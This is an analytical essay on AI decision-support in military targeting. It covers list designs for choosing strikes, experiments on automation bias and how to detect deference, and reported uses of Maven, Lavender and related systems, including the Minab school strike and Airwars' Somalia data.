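Finding the right distance is an even bigger problem. In the game, the researchers could adjust it until players saved the most tiles. A military that tuned its list at a weight of 3 would count every choice of the bridge as a loss, since the bridge scores 22 and the headquarters 25. If the estimates were accurate, the best list would therefore contain only the headquarters. At a weight of 5, it would contain only the bridge. Tuning would remove the choice between strikes on a par, which the list is meant to leave to the commander.

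Software designed to make human answers as accurate as possible may leave out the answer it ranks as most probable. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The person tends to confuse the first answer with the other two, but never confuses the second with the third. If the list contains only the second and third, the person is right 60 per cent of the time. The best list that starts from the top of the ranking contains all three answers, and the person is then right only 49 per cent of the time. Leaving out the top answer is a clever way to avoid mistakes with photographs, but with strikes it could mean hiding an admissible strike because commanders often choose it unwisely, which would be a judgment about the commanders and not about the strike.

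In the wildfire study, Straitouri and colleagues use the distance, which controls the size of the list, as their measure of human agency. That is reasonable in a game where every entry is the same kind of move. But a list of three times for bombing the same headquarters, ten minutes apart, gives a commander less freedom than a list of two strikes, one on the headquarters and one on the bridge. A better measure would account for how much the strikes differ in what they achieve and whom they endanger, and for whether the commander can decline to strike. Players in the game had to put out a tile at every turn, but a commander may have good reason to do nothing.

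The experiments are therefore evidence about accuracy, and they support removing options when a question has a right answer that people often miss, such as whether a strike would kill more civilians than another way of attacking the same target. They do not show whether a closed list preserves a commander's discretion, because they score every choice against one standard. Even the evidence about accuracy may not fully apply to trained officers, who may know more than online players about what the software has missed.

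### Three rules for strikes off the list

A military could restrict commanders to the strikes on the list, let them choose a strike outside it if they give written reasons, or show them the rejected strikes and explain why each was rejected. The third rule can be combined with either of the others.

| Rule | Time | Error | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Least, because the commander examines only the listed strikes | Blocks unwise departures but cannot recover a strike that the filter removed by mistake | Any listed strike, or none |
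| Open list with written reasons | More for each departure, which needs a reason and a legal check | Can recover lost strikes but also admits mistakes and prejudice | Any strike that passes the legal check |
| List with rejected strikes and grounds | Grows with the number of rejections | Can expose a faulty ground, if the commander notices it | Depends on whether the commander may order a rejected strike or only ask for a correction |

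*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations. One study it describes found that a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. Another, on sentencing, found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the advice. An open list could likewise let a commander act on both knowledge and prejudice. The software cannot easily distinguish the two, which is one argument for asking commanders for their reasons.

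*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised classroom experiment on the effect of requiring written reasons. The 129 students had written proposals for analysing data, and each received eight AI suggestions for revision, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a made-up or misapplied theory and cited references that did not exist. Students who had to justify their decisions accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, while those who only had to choose accepted 65 per cent. The students who gave reasons accepted sound suggestions at least as often (86 per cent against 81), but many of their reasons were superficial.

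These students had to justify accepting a suggestion as well as rejecting it. If a rule required reasons only for departures, staying on the list would take less effort than leaving it, and a commander who suspected an error might take a listed strike to avoid the paperwork. Asking for a short reason for every order would remove most of that difference in effort, though it would add some time to every decision.

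Whether a written reason is enough to revive a rejected strike should depend on why the software rejected it. The need to save the unit's last precision bomb may justify attacking the fuel depot, which the software removed only because the bridge is a better target. The software removed the vehicle workshop for excessive civilian harm, so the commander and a legal adviser would need to reassess that strike and conclude that the harm limit should not have ruled it out. If the unit has no aircraft for a strike, no written reason can revive it.

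A commander can tell whether a strike was wrongly rejected only by knowing the reasons for the rejection. Suppose the staff expected nine deaths at the headquarters, when the right estimate was five. A commander told only that the strike was "unlawful" would have little to go on. But if the staff reported "nine expected deaths, limit eight, including four in the rear apartment", a commander who knew that the apartment was empty could challenge the estimate. Even if the list was closed, the commander could ask the staff to correct the number and run the filter again.

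Wildfire players could see which tiles the software had excluded, but not why. The experiments described here did not test lists that gave reasons for rejection, so it is uncertain how often commanders would use those reasons to catch errors. With hundreds of candidates, the software could first show the rejected strikes that the commander needs to review for the legal check, then those that narrowly failed a test, and group the rest by reason for rejection.

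The commander could also name some promising strikes before seeing the list. Hullman and colleagues note that some people in an image-labelling study already worked this way, forming their own judgment and then checking whether the list contained it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) sets a suitable goal for the software, to recover what the human misses without degrading what the human already knows. If the commander named the fuel depot, the software would add the bridge and explain its advantage instead of silently deleting the depot. This would take longer, so it suits an attack planned over several days better than a decision that must be made in ninety seconds.

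The evidence is too limited to choose one rule for every strike. A reasonable compromise would require strikes removed as unlawful to be reassessed before a commander could order them, but let commanders order outclassed strikes for a stated reason. This would restrict commanders mainly where a mistake could make an attack illegal, and leave them more freedom where the software's measures may have omitted something they care about.

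### When the list holds one strike or none

A closed list with one strike is a recommendation that the commander can only approve or refuse. With a range of weights from 2 to 3.5, for example, only the headquarters would remain. The commander would need to know why it was the only option. If it was the only lawful candidate, the commander should check the legal judgments closely. If it beat other lawful strikes, the commander should examine the range of weights. If the planners had proposed nothing else, the commander could ask them for alternatives. The commander can't tell these cases apart from a screen that shows only "headquarters, five expected deaths".

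If the software rejects every strike as unlawful and the list is empty, no attack should go ahead unless someone finds an error or a new option. In the photograph experiment, people given an empty list could choose from all 16 categories, which made sense because one of them had to be right. The same rule here would offer the commander the strikes the software had just rejected.

The wildfire rule creates the opposite problem because it always keeps the option with the best score, so its list is never empty. With a harm limit of 0.03 expected deaths per point of advantage, all six strikes would be excessive, including the bridge at 0.04. The software would still list at least one of them if it applied the wildfire rule before removing unlawful strikes, so the legal filter has to run first. If no strike passes the filter, the planners can use the reasons for rejection to look for another way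 to attack, perhaps with a smaller bomb or at a different hour. An open list would not include that option either, because nobody has planned it yet.

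## Automation bias and the way options are shown

Dorsey points out that people often treat errors in decision-support systems as minor because they expect the human user to catch them. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking it, makes that expectation doubtful. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this tendency can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors.

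In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. An officer might attack the headquarters because it is on the list, although the drone picture shows washing on the balcony next door. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. The same officer might overlook a bus stopping on the bridge because no warning appeared. Psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied such errors in flight simulations in the 1990s. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and finds evidence of automation bias in newer uses of AI such as medical diagnosis.

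People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

### What the experiments found

The study closest to real targeting used a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments and tended to distrust the system's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Some of that distrust may be good judgment, particularly when a strike would kill many civilians.

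Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries who had done the same task three years earlier.

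In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and familiarity with AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in switching rates.

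Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure looks inflated, because it seems to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, and their 516 cadet rounds are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44 per cent of them).

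The public sample came from an earlier survey experiment on 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found the most over-reliance among people who knew a little about AI, and less among those who knew the most. That fits the West Point result, because the cadets knew more about AI than the public did.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. In their simulated drone mission, participants watched eight pictures flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but they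 did not know its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). In the second, their accuracy in those cases fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot's advice was random and people's first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with them.

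These results differ from West Point's partly because of how cases were counted. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at disagreements, while the West Point figures include rounds in which the AI repeated a person's own mistake. The tasks also differed in a way that matters for targeting. The cadets could compare the aircraft's shape with a guide, but people in the drone simulation had to rely on their memory of a picture shown for about two-thirds of a second. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer. People may defer most when they have nothing to check the machine against, and an officer who sees only "headquarters, five expected deaths" is in much the same position.

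Specialists defer too, though less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

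Less is known about how senior officers behave. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, but an officer's stated trust may not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. None of these experiments asked anyone to choose among several acceptable strikes, so applying their results to the list design takes some guesswork.

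### Where deference can enter the list design

A commander can defer to the list by trusting that every strike on it is lawful, by taking the first or highest-scoring one, or by not asking what is missing.

Trusting that every strike is lawful is the most dangerous of these habits, because it can turn a mistake in the filter into an unlawful attack. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot who supervises a drone and has to choose quickly from its list of targets. The pilot may not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly marked as a threat. Having to choose from a list makes this oversight easier, because it draws attention to the differences between the strikes and away from whether each one should be there.

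An officer who shares the assumption behind a software error will probably not question it. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of software that tracks how people walk and mistakes a disabled civilian for a threat. Likewise, an officer who believes that everybody living near a headquarters works for the enemy is unlikely to ask whether the estimate of civilian deaths is too low.

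Failing to ask what is missing is an error of omission. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an army reserve officer and data scientist, argues that software can make a commander's decision by controlling which options appear. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight. Talbert proposes that military doctrine state when software must show competing options or uncertainty. The list design already shows more than one option, and a separate page could also list the strikes it removed. But an officer who assumes that the filter was right will not open that page, so automation bias can defeat this remedy too.

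The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. An exercise could measure them by leaving an obviously useful strike off a list and recording how many officers ask about it.

### Why results do not correct the habit

Choosing the strike listed first is the hardest of these habits to detect. Researchers could count the cadets' errors because every aircraft was either friendly or hostile. If the headquarters (A), the bridge (B) and the ammunition store (D) are on a par, there is no single correct choice to compare the officer's with. If an officer takes the top strike every night, every order will be acceptable, and a reviewer who examines them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

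Experience does not help either. Suppose the officer attacks the bridge, the bridge falls and one person dies, as the staff had estimated. That result gives the officer no reason to choose differently next time. Nobody sees what would have happened if the officer had attacked the headquarters instead, and even someone who did could not say the officer had chosen the worse strike.

The habit of taking the first strike still matters, because it gives the choice to whoever decides how to sort the list. Suppose a unit receives a list like this one on 100 nights, and the officer takes the first strike out of habit on 40 of them, while the other 60 choices divide evenly among the three.

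| Order of the list | Average advantage per night | Expected deaths over 100 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Most advantage first (A, D, B) | 35.4 | 380 |
| Random order | 32.3 | 300 |
| Fewest deaths first (B, D, A) | 29.4 | 220 |

The two sorted lists differ by 160 expected deaths and 600 points of advantage, although every strike ordered came from the admissible set. Sorting therefore affects which strikes are chosen, even though an engineer might treat it as a question of layout. In the extreme case, an officer who always took the top strike from a list sorted by advantage would attack the headquarters every night, as a system with a single weight of 3 would recommend, and the benefit of using a range of weights would be lost.

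### A test with shuffled lists

A military can detect the habit by shuffling the lists. Suppose officers in an exercise see many lists of three strikes, each in a new random order, and choose the first strike 60 per cent of the time. Officers who paid no attention to order would still choose it a third of the time, because whichever strike they preferred would come first in a third of the lists. If *d* is the share of choices that simply defer to the top of the list, then:

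share choosing the first strike = *d* + (1 − *d*)/3

When *d* is 0.4, officers choose the first strike listed 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6 of the time. Deference accounts for 40 per cent of the choices, and the other 20 points come from officers whose preferred strike happened to be listed first. Without the shuffling, the same 60 per cent would be weak evidence of deference, because if the headquarters had always been at the top, the officers might have chosen it because they preferred it.

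The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The order is random and has nothing to do with the strikes. If the software put the headquarters first more often than the others, a real preference for it would look like deference.
- Officers who do not defer ignore the order completely. Someone who reads from the top and stops at the first strike that seems good enough is using some judgment, but will still favour the top of the list.
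- Officers who defer always take the first strike. Someone who always follows the highest displayed score would choose the first strike only a third of the time, and the test would miss them.
- There are enough choices to rule out luck. An officer who ignores order has about an 8 per cent chance of choosing the first strike at least six times in ten. Even 60 first choices out of 100 are compatible with anything from about 26 to 54 per cent deference.

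The remaining choices partly test the simple model. If it is right, officers should choose the options listed second and third about 20 per cent of the time each. If the split is 30 and 10, some officers are probably reading down the list and stopping early.

The test also doesn't show why an officer took the first strike. One officer may have studied all three, found no reason to prefer any, and taken the top one to save time, while another may never have looked past it. Asking each officer afterwards what the third strike was, and who lived near it, would help distinguish the two. This matters because only the officer who studied the strikes could have noticed an unlawful one.

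Measuring how much officers defer to scores requires a separate test. The exercise could show scores on a random half of the lists and hide them on the rest. If officers chose the top-scoring strike 70 per cent of the time when they saw the scores and 45 per cent when they did not, showing the scores would have raised that rate by 25 percentage points.

### Defaults, scores and casualty figures

The order of the options is one part of what the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock calls "choice architectures", the ways a system presents options and so influences the choice. In *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, Woodcock (2026) argues that people who use decision-support systems may keep the capacity to decide while the software shapes the setting in which they decide.

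The way options are shown also includes the default, which is whatever happens if the user does nothing or does the easiest thing. Talbert notes that if an officer needs one click to approve a target and five to question it, approval becomes the default. An experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong, supports the general point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. People who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

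Software could create a default by highlighting one strike on a list or opening its details first. A countdown that confirmed the highlighted strike when time ran out would be far worse, because an officer could then kill people by hesitating. The software would be safer if it confirmed nothing until the officer acted, and if choosing any strike or "do not strike" took the same number of clicks.

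Displayed scores can also mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. If the screen shows the scores at a weight of 3, the headquarters comes first, although the filter treated that ranking as only one of several reasonable ones. Showing each target's range of scores only partly solves this. Scores run from 15 to 30 for the headquarters, 17 to 26 for the ammunition store and 20 to 23 for the bridge. An officer who glances at the middle of each range will see 22.5 for the headquarters and 21.5 for the other two, and may conclude that the headquarters is slightly better.

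Casualty figures can influence an officer through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. If the screen shows five expected deaths and the officer then hears that the building next door may be occupied, the officer may raise the estimate only to six when the evidence supports nine.

A limit can also act as an anchor. Telling the officer that the headquarters strike stays within the harm limit at up to eight deaths helps check the estimate, but it may also make five deaths look comfortably low. Dorsey had a similar worry about casualty cutoffs. Showing the rejected strikes could have the same effect if one of them would have killed sixty people. These displays still seem worth having to catch errors, but the officer could describe who is likely to be near the target before seeing any numbers.

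### Remedies and the evidence for them

Shuffling the list is easy, and it stops the sorting rule from consistently favouring one kind of strike. An officer who always takes the first strike from a shuffled list is in effect choosing at random, which is fairer than following an order set by an engineer. None of the experiments described here varied the order of a list, so the argument for shuffling is based on probability alone. Shuffling also does not make anyone examine the strikes. If the filter has let an unlawful strike through, shuffling a list of three will put it at the top a third of the time.

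There is also a good argument for hiding the combined scores, but little direct evidence. The officer still needs to see the military advantage and the expected deaths separately, or there would be nothing to judge. Talbert suggests hiding the software's confidence in a target until the officer has recorded a first judgment, so that the number cannot influence that judgment.

Information about how thoroughly the software has been tested is different, and should probably stay visible. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still undergoing testing and training. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the description didn't predict its accuracy. The cadets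 might have responded just as readily to a contractor's exaggerated claims about testing.

The cadets, the medical experts and the people in the drone simulation all recorded an answer before they saw any advice. Many of those in the drone simulation still abandoned theirs, so recording an answer first is clearly not enough by itself. These experiments do not show whether it helped, because none had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

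Some support comes from a less serious task, planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which design features that made people think more analytically reduced their over-reliance on AI. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. For a list of strikes, recording facts and concerns would probably help an officer more than recording a favourite target. A note such as "ambulances use the bridge" gives the officer something to check the list against. If the note says only "headquarters", the officer has little reason to question a recommendation shown with high confidence.

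Talbert also proposes that the officer state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now, and that the strike be paused if the officer cannot. In the classroom experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions, which lends the proposal some support. Talbert warns that stating a reason can become a ritual. If officers copied the same sentence from one strike to the next, that would show it had become one.

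Indirect evidence supports planting faulty options in training. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A very good filter could therefore make officers careless, because after seeing 500 sound lists they have little reason to examine the next one closely. An exercise could include an excessive strike, or an estimate that leaves out an occupied apartment, and then show the officers what they missed.

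The planted faults would have to vary, or officers would learn to look only for occupied apartments. Most lists should contain no fault, since an officer who expects one in every list will start to reject sound strikes. Planted faults should be used only in training, because one in a real operation could kill someone.

A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but it may do less than its supporters hope. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts gave up a right answer in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure. If the same held for targeting, extra time might make mistakes smaller without making them rarer. This evidence is a weak basis for policy, because it comes from 38 errors and a comparison that the researchers treated as purely descriptive. Greipl also expects time restrictions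 to help somewhat but not to be enough. A required five-minute review doesn't ensure that an officer considers the other options, since the officer can spend all of it on the top strike.

Delay is also a military disadvantage, and Talbert would relax such safeguards in missile defence, where a delay of seconds can be fatal. But a commander choosing between fixed targets, such as a headquarters and a bridge, can usually wait five minutes.

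Explanations are another possible remedy. In the Israeli experiments, adding them reduced aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Showing the officer the drone picture and the source of each estimate may be safer than presenting an argument for the strike, because the officer can use the evidence to disagree.

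### Unaided commanders make mistakes too

A supporter of the list design could reply that this criticism holds the software to an unfair standard, because commanders without it also fix on the first plan they hear and stay too close to early estimates. A staff officer who briefs the headquarters strike first, with the best photographs, also influences the commander's choice. If the filter prevents more unlawful attacks than automation bias leads commanders to approve, civilians are better off with it.

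Distrusting an automated system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Talbert recounts two deadly mistakes in 2003 in which Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft, partly because they trusted automated classifications over contrary human observations. Simply telling officers to be more sceptical of automation would have been bad advice for the Vincennes crew, even though it would have been good advice for the Patriot crews.

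The reply is right that commanders with the list should be compared with commanders without it. Suppose a staff working without software would launch an excessive strike in 10 of every 100 attacks, and the filter lets one through in 5 of every 100. The filter would halve the rate even if commanders caught none of its errors. But if the software also let the unit attack three times as often, the unit would launch 15 excessive strikes in the time it previously took to launch 10. In this way, the speed and scale that worry Dorsey could increase civilian harm even as each decision became more accurate.

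The comparison also covers only wrong strikes. An officer who takes the first of three acceptable strikes every night makes no errors, so a better error rate cannot show how officers choose among acceptable strikes. If a military does not care which acceptable strike takes place, it can shuffle the list and accept the result. If it wants the officer's own judgment, it has to check for that directly, by testing how choices change with the order of the list and by asking officers what they knew about the strikes they turned down.

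Training exercises can measure both over-reliance and distrust by mixing planted faults with correct warnings that officers will be inclined to dismiss, such as an alert that a suspected military aircraft is an airliner. If instructors counted only the faults that officers caught, those who rejected every system output would score well.

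## Human approval and responsibility in current targeting

Armed forces already use software to find targets and plan strikes. Officials say humans approve the attacks, but in the best-known cases people dispute how much those humans checked.

### What current systems offer a commander

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to develop software that recognises people and vehicles in drone footage. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system in March 2026. He said it combined radar signals, images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action, including the direction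 of attack and the munitions to use.

Maven can propose targets too. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to the investigation, staff fed candidate sites into Maven before the war with Iran, and it recommended at least one as a target for the first day.

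Accounts differ on the role of Claude, an Anthropic language model used with Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The difference matters because an analyst has to do more work to turn a point of interest into a target than to approve a target the software suggests.

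Israel's two best-known systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender, which processes information about people. The Israeli military wrote in 2023 that Gospel helps it produce targets quickly and passes its recommendations to a human analyst. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. He reported that it marked about 37,000 people at its peak. The military denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack.

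| What the software offers | System | What a human still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed target | Maven, Gospel | Whether to accept it |
| People rated by suspected membership of an armed group | Lavender, according to press reports | Where to set the cut-off, and whether to attack each person |
| The unit best placed to strike | Maven | Whether to use that unit |
| Courses of action, with munitions | Maven | Which one to follow, if any |

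No publicly described system appears to give a commander an unranked list of acceptable strikes. Maven's courses of action come closest, but it is unclear from public descriptions whether the software ranks them. The courses of action may also be different ways to attack one target, which would give a commander a narrower choice than one between different targets, such as a headquarters and a bridge. The wars in Iran and Gaza therefore provide evidence about people approving targets with software's help, but only indirect evidence about commanders choosing from an unranked list.

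### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in a day works out at one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to treat this as the time someone had to review each strike, but it measures only how often the attackers hit a new target. The average review time depends on how many people were reviewing and for how long:

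average review time = (number of teams × hours each team worked) ÷ number of targets

If 50 teams had worked in parallel through all 24 hours, they would have had an average of 72 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Ten eight-hour days of work on the list before the war would have given them another four hours per target. These staffing numbers are invented, but militaries do prepare many targets in advance. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that American officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, and that planners reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

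Some reviews can be very short even when the average review time seems adequate. A team might spend two days on a command bunker and two minutes on a site that has been in the database for a decade. Bloomberg's sources said work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes, and that the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmations. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and make sure a target is legitimate.

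### The school in Minab

Information about targets prepared years ahead can also go out of date. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

American databases still listed the compound as a military site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Torpey, satellite images suggest that a wall separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

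The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff at US Central Command, which is responsible for American operations in the Middle East, had relied too heavily on Maven. These staff expected it to flag old records and contradictions, though it is unclear why. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites a CNN report whose sources said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if different people were involved. The two failures need different remedies, however. Software designers can add a missing warning, but if people routinely dismiss warnings, someone needs the time and authority to act on them.

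Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a third account, in which the early speculation about AI was wrong. This is easier to reconcile with the Bloomberg investigation than the headlines suggest, because none of these accounts claims that AI mistook a picture of the school for a base. People had left the wrong label in a database, and the software turned that label into a recommendation that other people trusted.

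Torpey reports that Palantir told Bloomberg it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The new features suggest that such a check was technically possible, though they do not prove that the earlier version was defective.

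Torpey reports that in recent years the Pentagon had also cut roughly 90 per cent of the staff from its teams for reducing civilian harm, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and that a formal investigation would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but an official said the command needed to examine the strike further. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

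Offering the commander a choice of strikes would not have prevented this mistake. Suppose the candidates had included the school compound, mislabeled as a Revolutionary Guard facility with no civilians expected inside, and a real naval base where two civilian deaths were expected. If the software gave both the same military advantage, it would have removed the naval base as the worse strike and kept the school on the list. The date of the last confirmed intelligence and the analyst's 2019 note would have helped the commander more than a second option.

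### Review times in Gaza

Abraham's article on Lavender contains a much more direct claim about review times than any inference from the 86 seconds. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person the system had marked, mainly to check that the target was male, before authorising an attack. They said the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked that person. They also said an earlier sample check had found that about one in ten markings was wrong.

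At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10 per cent of the names were wrongly marked and the officer caught none of the errors, he or she would have approved about 3,700 people by mistake. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because the military did not attack everyone Lavender marked.

The Israeli military rejected the account. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each strike.

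The rules described in the denial could exist even if officers did not follow them properly, as the officers' accounts suggest. But Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell how typical their experience was or how much work other analysts did before a name reached these officers. Logs showing how long officers spent on each name would help settle the dispute, but the military has not published any.

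### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Single incidents and anonymous testimony cannot show whether targeting software increases civilian harm overall. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, looked for a pattern in Somalia, where Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. Its analysis, presented in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), compares alleged American strikes in the two years before the software arrived with those in the two years after. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

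| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance.

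Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and civilian deaths without new software.

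The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. Its analysis does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it did. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence the software reduced harm. That is a fair challenge to people who promise more precise strikes, though looser rules could have hidden a real improvement. Asked about the findings, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians.

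The software has also changed a lot since then. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions. The Somalia figures are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the 2026 software, but they illustrate how total deaths can rise mainly because a military attacks more often.

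### Who answers for a strike that should not have been listed

Suppose a commander chooses a strike on a headquarters from a list screened by software, and it kills nine people because the staff missed an occupied apartment. The software should have removed that strike, but the commander must still answer for the decision, because the legal duties to verify a target and limit civilian harm apply to anyone who decides on an attack. Whether the commander is guilty of a crime, however, depends largely on what they knew.

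Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who believed the estimate of five deaths did not know this, even if the check was careless, though a careless check may have broken the duty to take precautions. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, falls between carelessness and knowledge. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I treats recklessness as enough for some grave breaches, including wilfully making civilians the object of an attack, but lawyers disagree about how far this extends in other courts.

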